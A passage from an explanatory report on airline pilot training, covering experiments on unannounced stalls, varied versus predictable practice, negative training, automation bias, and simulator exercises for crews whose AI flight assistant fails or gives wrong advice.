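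Pilots can fail to recognize a problem in more than one way. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt* describes an experiment in which every pilot lowered the nose when they expected a stall, and none reduced power. When the stall was unexpected, some pilots reduced power after the stall horn sounded. They had spent longer looking at the flight instruments, so they may have seen that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. Others didn't lower the nose. They had looked less at the altimeter and the vertical speed, and may not have noticed a problem at all. More practice at lowering the nose probably wouldn't help either group much.

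EASA warns that startle can also make pilots abandon a procedure they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) describes some recent accidents in which airline pilots facing a sudden crisis reacted wrongly or failed to react in time.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether airline training prepares pilots for emergencies that don't follow the training routine. They presented 18 Boeing 747 pilots with a stall, wind shear and an engine failure, which airline pilots practise regularly. The pilots faced these events both as they knew them from training and less predictably, as they might occur on a real flight.

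The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when events came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had memorised responses tied to the training situation. Aviation Week's *NASA*, a news report on the study, describes the 18 pilots as seasoned captains and first officers, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

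Different pilots did different things, rather than all doing the same things late, which suggests that they were deciding for themselves what the event was and what it required. Their training had given them little practice at that, because they usually knew beforehand which failures were coming.

Landman and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this experiment when they designed their 2017 stall test. Casner and colleagues did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. The less predictable versions also differed from the training versions in more than being unannounced, so it is hard to tell how much of the pilots' trouble came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar form. The 2017 experiment used the same stall with and without warning, and showed that surprise alone can disrupt a practised response.

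These results matter for training even when the emergency is a familiar one. If pilots have trouble with a practised emergency when it takes a new form, the same drills are unlikely to prepare them for an entirely new emergency.

### Unannounced stalls in a Boeing 737 simulator

The FAA found a similar problem in a larger group of 45 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) mainly compared ways of simulating a stall, but the researchers began by surprising the pilots.

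The researchers told the pilots that they would fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington to get used to the simulator, and that they should expect to abandon the landing at 480 feet. The autopilot was flying when, at 2,100 feet, a tailwind built up to 74 knots within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. The researchers chose such an extreme wind because pilots would probably have noticed a gentler loss of speed and prevented the stall.

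The pilots had all heard a briefing on the recovery procedure. Its central step is to push the nose down and hold it there until the stall warning stops. Levelling the wings and adding thrust come later. All 45 pilots recovered, but few followed the procedure:

| What the pilots did | Number out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Held the nose down until the warning stopped | 19 |
| Gave lowering the nose priority over levelling the wings | 20 |
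| Largely kept off the rudder pedals during the warning | 23 |
| Added thrust at an acceptable point | 34 |
| Did all of these | 10 |

One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" while failing to do it. His aircraft, which started less than 2,000 feet above the ground, rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. Afterwards he said he had known what to do but could not make himself do it, so another briefing would not have helped him.

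This cannot all be attributed to surprise, because Schroeder and colleagues had no comparison group that expected the stall. They also report that many pilots were not proficient on their first announced stall later in the session. The procedure was fairly new, and the pilots had heard about it but had not yet practised it in the experiment. For years, airlines had taught them to add thrust and lose as little height as possible, and Schroeder and colleagues think training still has to undo this habit.

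With an instructor's help, the pilots learned quickly. They repeated two kinds of announced stall until they had recovered well twice from each, and the average pilot then did well in a check. But the researchers announced the check too and didn't test the pilots with another surprise stall, so the results can't show whether the pilots would have held the nose down in one.

### How varied practice works

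An instructor can make practice less predictable in several ways, each of which exercises something that a fixed drill leaves out.

The simplest way to make training less predictable is for the instructor to tell the pilot only that something will go wrong, or to say nothing. The pilot then has to notice the problem and identify it before responding, as on a real flight. In the terms of the reframing model, the pilot practises finding a frame that a full briefing would have supplied.

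Instructors can also vary the details of a failure. An engine may fail early or late, on the left or on the right, in calm air or in a crosswind. Pilots who always see the same version may learn to respond to an incidental feature, such as the point on the route where the failure occurs. If that feature keeps changing, they are more likely to learn the features that matter, such as the aircraft turning towards the failed engine.

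The instructor can also mix different types of problem, as mathematics teachers do when they put several kinds of exercise on one page. A pupil with twenty problems that all need the same formula practises using it but not choosing it. Similarly, a pilot who has just handled three engine failures will suspect a fourth, usually correctly, and so gets less practice at working out what has gone wrong.

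Varied and unannounced practice is harder and slower, at least at first. It also takes more preparation, because pilots talk to each other about their simulator sessions, and a "surprise" used in every session soon becomes a new drill. This may partly explain why practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots in Casner's later experiment.

### Half an hour of practice, then a new problem

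In 2018, Landman and colleagues published the most direct comparison of varied and predictable practice. They taught 20 airline pilots to manage uneven thrust in a simulated Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft that handles very differently from an airliner.

When one engine fails, the other pulls the nose towards the failed engine. In the Seneca, the working propeller also blows extra air over its own wing, which lifts that wing and rolls the aircraft. The pilot can hold the aircraft straight with the rudder and the ailerons (the surfaces that control roll), but these become less effective as the speed falls. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer overcome the pull of one engine at high power. The pilot then has to lower the nose to gain speed or reduce power on the good engine, which feels wrong in an aircraft that is already slow.

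This principle also matters outside the laboratory. In 1989, United Airlines flight 232 lost all hydraulic pressure, and its crew used the thrust levers to control the airliner until it was close to the ground. It crashed on landing, but as Hancock and colleagues recount, many of those on board survived.

Both groups in the 2018 experiment flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all. There were six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with a faulty rudder, and four low passes with an engine failure. The groups differed in how the researchers arranged these runs:

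- The predictable group flew all the runs of one type together and mostly repeated an identical failure. The researchers told the pilots beforehand what would fail and how to respond. On the take-offs, they also told them when the engine would fail and whether to stop or continue.
- The varied group switched to a different type after every two runs. The side and timing of the failures changed, as did the wind, the turbulence and the visibility. Before the first run of each pair, the pilots knew only that something would fail. The researchers explained the problem and the remedy before the second.

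The varied group therefore got the same instruction, but only after trying to solve the problem. These pilots were slower to name the failures during practice, so an instructor judging by how smoothly the sessions went would have preferred the predictable method.

For the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport and flew a circuit back to its only runway. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during take-off. At 490 feet, the left engine faltered for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilots that neither engine was reliable. Later the rudder lost 80 per cent of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately but never together, and they had not practised landing with either failure. They had to work out that slowing down to land would make the aircraft harder to control.

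| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final part flown with uneven power in the helpful direction | 46% | 18% |

The gap in landings is hard to attribute to chance, although its true size is uncertain with only ten pilots in each group. The power settings help explain it. The pilots with varied practice approached with little power on the good engine, so they kept control at low speed. Three pilots in the other group lost control of the roll and made it worse by adding power, which is usually a sensible habit in a slow aircraft.

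Two pilots in the predictable group used uneven power only in the wrong direction. Every engine failure this group had handled in the air had been on the left, but in the test the right engine lost thrust. The two pilots may have been repeating what had worked in practice. Two cases are too few to confirm this, but fixed practice would be expected to produce this kind of mistake.

### What carried over and what did not

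The pilots with varied practice were not clearly better at diagnosis. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds to name the engine failure. The varied group seemed quicker to name the rudder failure, at 11 seconds compared with 24, but so few pilots named it that this difference could easily be chance. The groups differed more clearly in how they flew and how well they felt they understood the events. The COOL routine likewise improved decisions but not diagnosis.

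Before the main test, all the pilots had faced an unrelated surprise in which the displayed airspeed fell further and further below the true speed from lift-off. None of their practice had involved false readings. Nine pilots in each group identified the problem. They took an average of 118 seconds in the varied group and 136 in the predictable group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' ratings of surprise were similar, and their average ratings of startle were identical.

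Varied practice therefore helped pilots apply the practised principle to a new problem. If it had made them better at coping with surprise in general, the varied group should also have done better with the false airspeed. With ten pilots in each group, a modest general benefit could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the difference in the landings.

The later paper *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, citing work by Landman and colleagues, suggests that training with variable, unexpected scenarios could also extinguish the stronger startle that comes with fear. The 2018 results give little support for this. Startle was slightly lower in the varied group during the main test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the groups did not differ during the false airspeed.

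Landman and colleagues note that the practice was brief, that they did not train the pilots to proficiency, and that the test followed almost immediately. Nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until a recurrent session six months later. The predictable group might also have caught up with more time. Because the varied practice combined withheld information, changed details and mixed problems, the experiment can't show which helped most.

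The difference in landings remained significant when the researchers left out three pilots in the varied group who had lost control of the roll during practice. That experience could have taught them more than the variation did. The researchers also found no difference between the groups in tests of hand-flying before and after the practice, so better handling skill does not explain the result.

This partly supports premise 2. Practice can carry over to a combination of failures the crew has never met, if they have practised the underlying principle in enough different forms. It is much less clear that practice carries over to an event that involves a different principle. Hancock and colleagues report that some pilots with fewer flying hours used past experience to manage an unexpected event while some with more hours did not, so extensive experience doesn't guarantee that a pilot will see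 how it applies to a new event.

An AI assistant would mostly help with diagnosis and planning, and the 2018 experiment tested neither in much depth. Varied practice seems likely to help with these too. Pilots who plan diversions around closed airports, weak brakes and sick passengers have to think about what makes an airport suitable, which they can skip if they always divert to the same airport in the simulator. But no experiment described here tested varied practice at planning a diversion.

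### Stall drills that taught the wrong habit

Drilling a response makes it reliable whether or not it is right. Training that unintentionally teaches something false or harmful, and so may reduce safety, is called negative training. The best-known example in aviation is how airlines used to teach stalls.

Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, describes the old "stall series" in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*. Simulators could not reproduce a real stall, so pilots practised only the approach to one. When the stall warning came on, they added power and adjusted the nose carefully, and they had to recover without losing height to show proficiency. This can work if the wings are still producing enough lift, but in a full stall the pilot has to lower the nose and accept the loss of height. Cox recalls that airline pilots could all fly the series easily because it was so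 predictable.

Cox did not think anyone mistook this for the way to recover from a real stall until a cargo DC-8 crashed near Narrows, Virginia, in December 1996. The crew had stalled it on purpose during a test flight and kept the nose high as it fell. All six people on board died. A senior manager at the company had insisted that pilots use power to recover its DC-8s from stalls, and the company's simulator let the misconception continue.

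On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The captain repeatedly pulled back on the controls when he should have lowered the nose. Peng and colleagues note that this overrode an automatic safety system. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Cox argues that pulling back fit the goal of level flight that the captain had learned in training, and that he lacked the experience of real stalls that older airline pilots often had from military flying.

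That explanation is plausible but hard to prove. The old drill did not teach pilots to pull back repeatedly while the aircraft stalled, which is different from trying to hold height. Landman and colleagues mention the same accident as one where people suspect surprise and startle played a part. The two explanations could both be right, since a surprised pilot may fall back on the most familiar goal, which for many pilots was to avoid losing height. In the FAA's surprise stalls, some pilots were reluctant to lower the nose below the horizon even after a briefing, which fits this account.

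US regulators later changed the stall-training rule, and Cox counts no accident since 2009 in which an airline pilot mismanaged a stall. This is encouraging, but such accidents were already rare and other things changed in the same years, so we can't attribute the record entirely to the training.

The old drill survived for so long partly because pilots were taught to hold height and examiners rewarded them for it, so the checks didn't expose the mistake. An airline that drilled its crews to deal with an AI assistant's failures could make a similar mistake if its simulator reproduced only the failures that were easy to program. The crews might become very good at handling a blank screen but learn to trust anything shown on a working one.

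### Flying past the warnings

To practise recovering from a full stall, a trainee has to enter one, often by ignoring warnings that should prompt an immediate response. This began to worry airlines once simulators could reproduce full stalls. Some training experts feared it would teach pilots to react late. Others thought that pilots could easily tell an exercise from a real flight and needed to feel a stall develop.

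*Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment on this question with 40 airline pilots. *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) is a shorter account of it. Half the pilots flew into each stall themselves, setting the thrust to idle, letting the speed fall and continuing past the early warnings to the point where they had to recover. The others began with the simulator paused at that point and recovered as soon as it started moving. Both groups practised 12 recoveries, half at 10,000 feet and half at 38,000.

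A sudden gust then stalled the aircraft while the pilots were busy with an autopilot setting. Those who had practised flying past the warnings began to push the nose down after an average of 2.4 seconds, and the others after 2.5. The feared habit did not appear, at least after one half-hour session. Given the spread of the results, the practice is unlikely to have delayed the pilots' response by more than about a fifth of a second.

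Pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves tended to push the nose down less forcefully than the others, which Landman and colleagues point out could mean better control or more hesitation. These pilots also felt more time pressure during the surprise stall than in an announced stall before the training, while the others felt about the same in both. The pilots who had flown into the stalls may have felt rushed because they had always chosen when the stall would begin during practice.

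On the other hand, flying into the stalls may have taught pilots to recognise them better. In a separate test, pilots judged whether each of six situations was a stall, with the airspeed display covered. Four of the 20 who had started from a paused simulator mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, but none of those who had flown into the stalls did. The crew of Air France flight 447 may have made the opposite mistake, taking a stall for excessive speed. However, the overall difference in recognition was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers compared so many measures that a few differences would probably arise by chance.

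The pilots in the experiment were experienced, already knew how to respond to a stall warning, and knew why they were ignoring it in the exercise. The old stall series, by contrast, presented the wrong priority as the correct technique and repeated it for years. The experiment doesn't rule out harm from exercises that pilots repeat many times without being told that the behaviour is artificial.

Landman and colleagues advise airlines to have trainees fly into some stalls to learn the signs and take over suddenly in others to practise responding quickly. They recommend starting these takeovers with the simulator already moving, because real emergencies don't begin with a pause.

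### When to drill and when to vary

A fixed drill suits an emergency in which the first actions are always the same and the crew has only seconds to take them, such as putting on oxygen masks when the cabin loses pressure or lowering the nose in a stall. Varying the response itself would make it less reliable. Crews also need a correct basic technique before they can adapt it, and an instructor can teach that most easily by announcing the exercise and repeating it.

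Once pilots know a drill, the instructor can vary what leads up to it. A stall, for example, might come during a turn, after a false speed reading or while the crew is dealing with a radio call. The pilots still push the nose down, but they have to recognise the stall first. Some exercises should look like a stall without being one, so that the pilots learn when not to use the drill.

Varied practice matters most when the right response depends on the circumstances. Choosing a diversion airport, combining two conflicting checklists and landing an aircraft with damaged controls all require the crew to understand the problem. Hancock and colleagues warn that "if-then" checklists can't keep up with the growing number of states that a complex aircraft can be in. Adding a drill for each new state would use simulator time and still leave some states uncovered.

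Landman and colleagues did not establish how much variation is best or when in a pilot's training it should begin. Starting with a drill and then varying it is sensible, but none of these experiments compared that order with the reverse. Too much variety too early could leave a pilot vaguely familiar with many problems but unable to respond reliably to any of them.

Pilots need both fixed drills and varied, unannounced practice to prepare for losing an AI assistant. Crews could drill the first steps, such as confirming that the assistant has failed and agreeing who will take over its tasks. Those tasks will differ from flight to flight, so pilots need to practise them under changing conditions, without being told when the assistant will stop being useful.

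## Practising with the assistant switched off or giving wrong advice

Premise 3 holds only if crews notice in time that the assistant is missing or wrong, and in the experiments described so far people often didn't. Training might improve this. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But several experiments suggest that training can reduce some of these errors without eliminating them. The benefit seems to depend heavily on which failures people meet in training.

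### Four exercises

The simplest exercise is to leave the assistant off from the start. The crew gathers weather information, works out the fuel and compares airports unaided. This keeps those skills in use and lets the instructor see which have faded. It doesn't train pilots to notice when the assistant has failed or is giving wrong advice, because they already know it is off.

Switching the assistant off may not remove its influence either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made a systematic error. Participants kept making the same error after the AI was removed, although the task was easy to do well without help. A pilot whose assistant never accounts for traffic might likewise forget it when planning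 alone, so an instructor should watch for what the pilot leaves out.

Another exercise removes the assistant mid-task, for example while the crew is comparing three airports. The pilots must work out which of their figures came from the assistant, whether these are still current, and who will take over its unfinished work. This may be harder than starting without help, because they inherit a half-finished plan they didn't make. But a blank screen is easy to notice, so this exercise also teaches little about detecting when the assistant has failed.

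In a silent-failure exercise, the assistant keeps running but does not report a real fault, such as a slow fuel leak. The crew can find the fault only by checking the fuel against the flight plan without being prompted. This trains the monitoring that prevents errors of omission, but it gives the crew no practice in judging advice. It also needs a long, quiet stretch of flight, which is hard to fit into a four-hour simulator session.

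Finally, the assistant can give plausible but wrong advice. The crew must compare the advice with other information and perhaps abandon an explanation they have accepted. This is the most direct practice in avoiding errors of commission. It doesn't train pilots to search for problems when the assistant is quiet, and a crew that expects a trick may reject whatever the assistant recommends. This exercise is also the hardest to write, because the pilots must have the information they need to catch the error.

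### Letting people see the aid fail

Practice with silent failures can help people notice later ones. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the readings themselves. They had already spent a four-hour session learning to find faults without the aid.

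The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also stayed silent about two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers told these students which faults they had detected. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced silent failures.

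When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. Airlines would prefer their pilots to learn this in a simulator rather than in flight.

The practice did not help students spot wrong advice. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who caught the error had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for the others.

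An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, also with 24 people, found the reverse pattern. Participants who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was quiet.

Another experiment, published in 2016, left a week between training and test, which is a little closer to airline conditions. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. An airline that practised only missed faults would therefore neglect wrong diagnoses, which may be more dangerous.

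The best evidence that people can learn to reject wrong advice comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They gave 88 engineering students a similar life-support task. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. These are the numbers who followed that last diagnosis:

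| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The totals are encouraging, but nearly all the benefit appeared in the students who saw only five correct diagnoses in between. The numbers are too small to show that the effect wore off, but there is also little reason in them to believe it would last six months, during which an airline pilot sees hundreds of good recommendations.

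Telling people to check may not be enough. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had been, four of those five could not report them correctly, and three remembered a gas flow as normal when it was much too low. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis had also looked at all the necessary information. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Pilots might avoid it by first saying what a reading should be if the advice is correct and only then looking at it, though the experiments didn't test this.

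Most of the people in these experiments were not pilots, and they used the aid for hours rather than years. Students have less experience than an airline crew but also fewer habits to overcome. Similar exercises are possible with pilots. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (2024), Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues trained 45 general aviation pilots to diagnose autopilot failures in a simulator. Some of the pilots did not know beforehand what would fail. But an autopilot failure often shows in how the aircraft moves, whereas bad advice about an airport may have no visible effect until the landing.

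### Warnings and courses

A warning costs much less than a simulator exercise. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs, those told they *could* check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong ones. Those told they *must* check followed 3.31, and those taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them followed 2.59.

Explaining the mistake therefore worked better than ordering people to check. But even the best group followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions, and none of the briefings significantly reduced how many events students missed when the aid was silent.

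Newer studies of AI have similar results. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute had people classify fictional tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Among 175 university students, those who heard that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time were less likely to follow its errors than those who heard that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A more general warning also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the last experiment, though, even people who had heard the warning made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

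Longer courses don't fully protect people from wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

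All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that a large problem remained afterwards. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some of 72 AI-trained doctors saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on evaluations by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without these cues. The cues are useful, but they improve the display rather than the doctor's own skill, and a pilot could come to depend on them as well as on the assistant.

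Forming a view before seeing the assistant's advice is a more promising habit to train. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who did this were less easily misled. Some pilots in the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues wanted the software to hide its recommendation until the crew had decided.

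### A hydraulic fault and a runway that is too short

Seventeen of the 32 pilots in the diversion study wanted to know exactly what the software took into account, including whether its stopping margin allowed for reduced performance after a technical failure. The following session builds on that question. It is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

Late in a flight, a storm closes the destination. Soon afterwards, one hydraulic system loses its fluid. The pilots complete the checklist and learn that they must multiply the normal landing distance by 1.5 because the brakes are weaker. They have fuel for 75 minutes, 30 of which they must keep in reserve. The assistant then recommends Airport A, where the weather is good. Airport B has a strong crosswind, but it is within limits.

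| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes in the opposite direction |
| Runway length | 2,200 m | 3,000 m |
| Landing distance displayed by the assistant | 1,700 m | 1,700 m |
| Landing distance with the weakened brakes | 2,550 m | 2,550 m |
| Runway left over with the weakened brakes | 350 m too short | 450 m |

The pilots have just read about the brakes in the checklist, so they should be suspicious when the assistant gives 1,700 metres, which is roughly what they would expect on an ordinary day. Another cue is that the assistant's explanation mentions the weather, the fuel and the flying time but not the brakes.

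Before looking at the assistant's recommendation, the pilots should agree on what the airport must offer, starting with a long runway. While one flies, the other multiplies the normal landing distance in the aircraft's manual by 1.5 and compares the result with the runway length on the chart. Asking the assistant to confirm its own figure would not help, because it would probably leave out the brakes again. This independent check should take about three minutes.

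The crew has 75 minutes of fuel, must keep 30 in reserve, and needs 30 to reach Airport B. If it circles where it is, it can wait 15 minutes before leaving for Airport B. If it turns towards Airport A at once, it has only seven and a half minutes before it must turn back, because each minute uses fuel and also adds a minute to the flight to Airport B. After *t* minutes, it has 45 − *t* minutes of fuel above the reserve and needs 30 + *t* minutes to reach Airport B. A crew that finds the mistake after five minutes can still turn back, but after ten it would need 40 minutes of fuel and have only 35 above the reserve.

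**What the instructor observes.** The instructor gives no hints and notes when a pilot first connects the brakes with the runway, where the pilots get their landing distance, and whether they say aloud that the two figures disagree. The choice of airport is weaker evidence, since a crew might choose Airport B because they know it well and never notice the mistake. Once the pilots have committed to an airport, the instructor can pause the simulator and ask each of them what landing distance they saw and what it assumed about the brakes. This would help to identify a pilot who looked at the information but didn't take it in.

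In the debrief, the instructor asks the pilots to explain their decision before revealing the error, because once they know about it they may remember being more suspicious than they were. What they practise next depends on what went wrong. Pilots who never checked the distance should practise checking it before they commit to an airport. Those who read both figures without connecting them could practise stating the assumptions behind each one. Those who spotted the mistake but struggled to find a better airport need to plan more diversions with the assistant off.

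The crew then flies a shorter exercise with different details. This time the assistant's recommendation might look odd but be correct, so the pilots can't succeed just by rejecting it.

### Would pilots learn to distrust a useful assistant?

An assistant that keeps failing in the simulator might teach pilots to ignore it in flight, even when it could save them time or point out something they had missed. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues is partly reassuring. Students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start lost a lot of trust in the aid and regained it only after about 20 correct diagnoses. But they kept checking carefully as their trust returned. They looked at 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen the aid fail.

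Checking the assistant's advice more often is harmless if there is time, but rejecting it more often can do harm. Suppose an assistant gives one wrong recommendation in 500, and training makes pilots reject a tenth of the correct ones. They would then reject about 50 good recommendations for every bad one they had a chance to catch. Those rejections would matter little if the pilots' own choices were nearly as good, but they would matter a lot if the assistant had found the only airport the pilots could safely reach.

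The aim is therefore for pilots to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes. Changing how often people follow advice is easier. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice but also 28 per cent of the correct advice. Displaying the advice differently changed how often they followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct from wrong advice. Training could have the same weakness, so exercises need to include both.

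Staged failures also give pilots a false impression of how often the assistant fails. Pilots are used to this with engines, which fail far more often in the simulator than in flight, and routine flying corrects the impression. Routine flying is less reliable for correcting impressions of the assistant's advice, because a crew that follows a slightly poor recommendation and lands safely may never learn that it was poor.

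A high failure rate doesn't necessarily make people suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 46 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. People can't learn from errors they don't discover, so in pilot training the debrief may matter more than the number of failures.

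The order of the exercises probably matters too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Vicente and Matute point out that seeing an AI fail early can make people less inclined to follow it, but may also make them too reluctant to use it. An airline could let pilots see the assistant both work well and fail in their first few sessions, and tell them that it fails more often in the simulator than in flight.

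### Unlisted errors and new versions

Nobody can list all the mistakes a learned model might make. An instructor can script a recommendation that ignores weak brakes, but the next real error may involve a closed taxiway or a misunderstood radio message. This is probably a serious problem, because in the life-support experiments, practice with one type of failure did not protect people against another.

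Varied practice might help, as it did when pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment had to land with a new combination of failures. One exercise could leave a fact out of the assistant's data, another could give it an outdated weather report, and another could have it attribute two unrelated faults to a single cause. In each exercise, pilots could also practise asking what the advice assumes and which of those assumptions they can check. The approach is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested whether it prepares people for errors they haven't met.

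*Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) recommends scenarios in which the AI's behaviour is ambiguous and there is no clear right answer. Such scenarios would suit training for unforeseen events, where even the instructor might not know whether to accept the AI's advice. But it is hard to give pilots useful feedback on a decision that has no right answer, so these scenarios would work better as an addition to exercises with a definite error. The paper bases its proposal on theory and existing training methods, not on an experiment.

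They also want pilots to learn to recognise when a system's behaviour has changed. An assistant could change gradually, if it keeps learning in service, or all at once, when its developer releases an update. Suppose one version often fails to account for weak brakes, and crews learn to check for this. The next version corrects the problem but handles wet runways badly. The pilots may keep looking for the old mistake and miss the new one, or hear that the developer has fixed the problem and stop checking.

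The simulator may also run a different version of the assistant from the one in the aircraft. Even if the versions match, a language model may word its advice differently each time, so one crew may get more persuasive advice than another in the same exercise. Scripting the wrong advice gives every crew the same wording, but the script can become outdated, and pilots may learn to recognise its style.

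An airline could rerun its training scenarios on each new version of the assistant before crews use it, and tell pilots what has changed. If the update introduces a new type of error, a short exercise before the next recurrent session would be safer than a written notice, because warnings achieved little in the experiments. The most durable skills are those that don't depend on the version, such as working out the landing distance from the aircraft's manual.

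## What recurrent training and checks require and what they test

Airline pilots already return to the simulator every six to twelve months, so there are sessions in which they could practise without an AI assistant. Premise 4 also requires that these sessions include the tasks an assistant would take over, and that the checks reveal which pilots can no longer do those tasks alone. Current rules guarantee practice at handling engine failures and stalls, but how much pilots practise diagnosis and planning depends largely on which scenarios their airline chooses.

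### A pilot's training year

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, wants airlines to check their pilots' flying and emergency procedures twice a year. The United States and Europe each have their own version. These are the standard programmes, though many airlines use one of the alternatives described below:

| | US captain | US first officer | European captain or first officer |
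|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulator | A check every 12 months, and another check or a training session about halfway between | A check or a training session every 12 months, and at least every 24 months a check or a complete simulated flight | An airline check every 6 months and a licence check every 12, usually combined with one of the airline checks |
| On a normal flight | A check every 12 months | None required | A check every 12 months |

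A US training session that replaces a check must give the pilot at least four hours at the controls. The standard European programme specifies content more than hours, but many airlines schedule two four-hour sessions twice a year, or about 16 hours a year. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, that is one simulator hour for every 50 in the air.

In the United States, the examiner is an FAA inspector or, much more often, an airline pilot the FAA has approved for the job. In Europe, a certified examiner conducts the licence check, and a captain the airline has nominated can conduct the check on a normal flight.

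Engine failures make up most of the European airline check. The pilot abandons one take-off and continues another after an engine fails, then flies an approach, a missed approach and a landing on the remaining engine. The pilot also flies an approach without electronic guidance on the descent path. Airlines must train pilots for the major failures of the aircraft's other systems over three years. The US check has more items, including holding patterns, steep turns and approaches to a stall, but engine failures are prominent there too.

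This emphasis is reasonable, because pilots have little time to respond to an engine failure at take-off and poor technique can be dangerous. But the lists cover little of the work that an AI assistant would do. A pilot can complete every item on the European list without choosing a diversion airport or working out why two instruments show different readings.

To qualify on a new aircraft type, a European pilot must fly an approach by hand without the flight director (a raw data approach), but the yearly licence check doesn't have to include one. This may explain why about a fifth of the pilots in Ebbatson's study passed their licence check but flew a noticeably weaker raw data approach just afterwards.

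When US examiners judge a pilot, they must consider how the pilot analyses and acts in situations for which no procedure exists, which is almost the definition of an unforeseen event. But every manoeuvre on the list has a procedure, so an examiner who keeps to the list will rarely see a pilot handle such a situation.

### Why checks are predictable

Repeated failures in checks can end a pilot's career, so pilots have a strong claim to equal treatment. If one examiner sets a simple engine failure and another adds a fire, a crosswind and a sick passenger, the results depend as much on the examiner as on the pilot. An airline also needs comparable results to tell whether its pilots are getting better or worse. A regulator wants every pilot to show certain essential skills, and examiners who chose exercises freely might not test them all.

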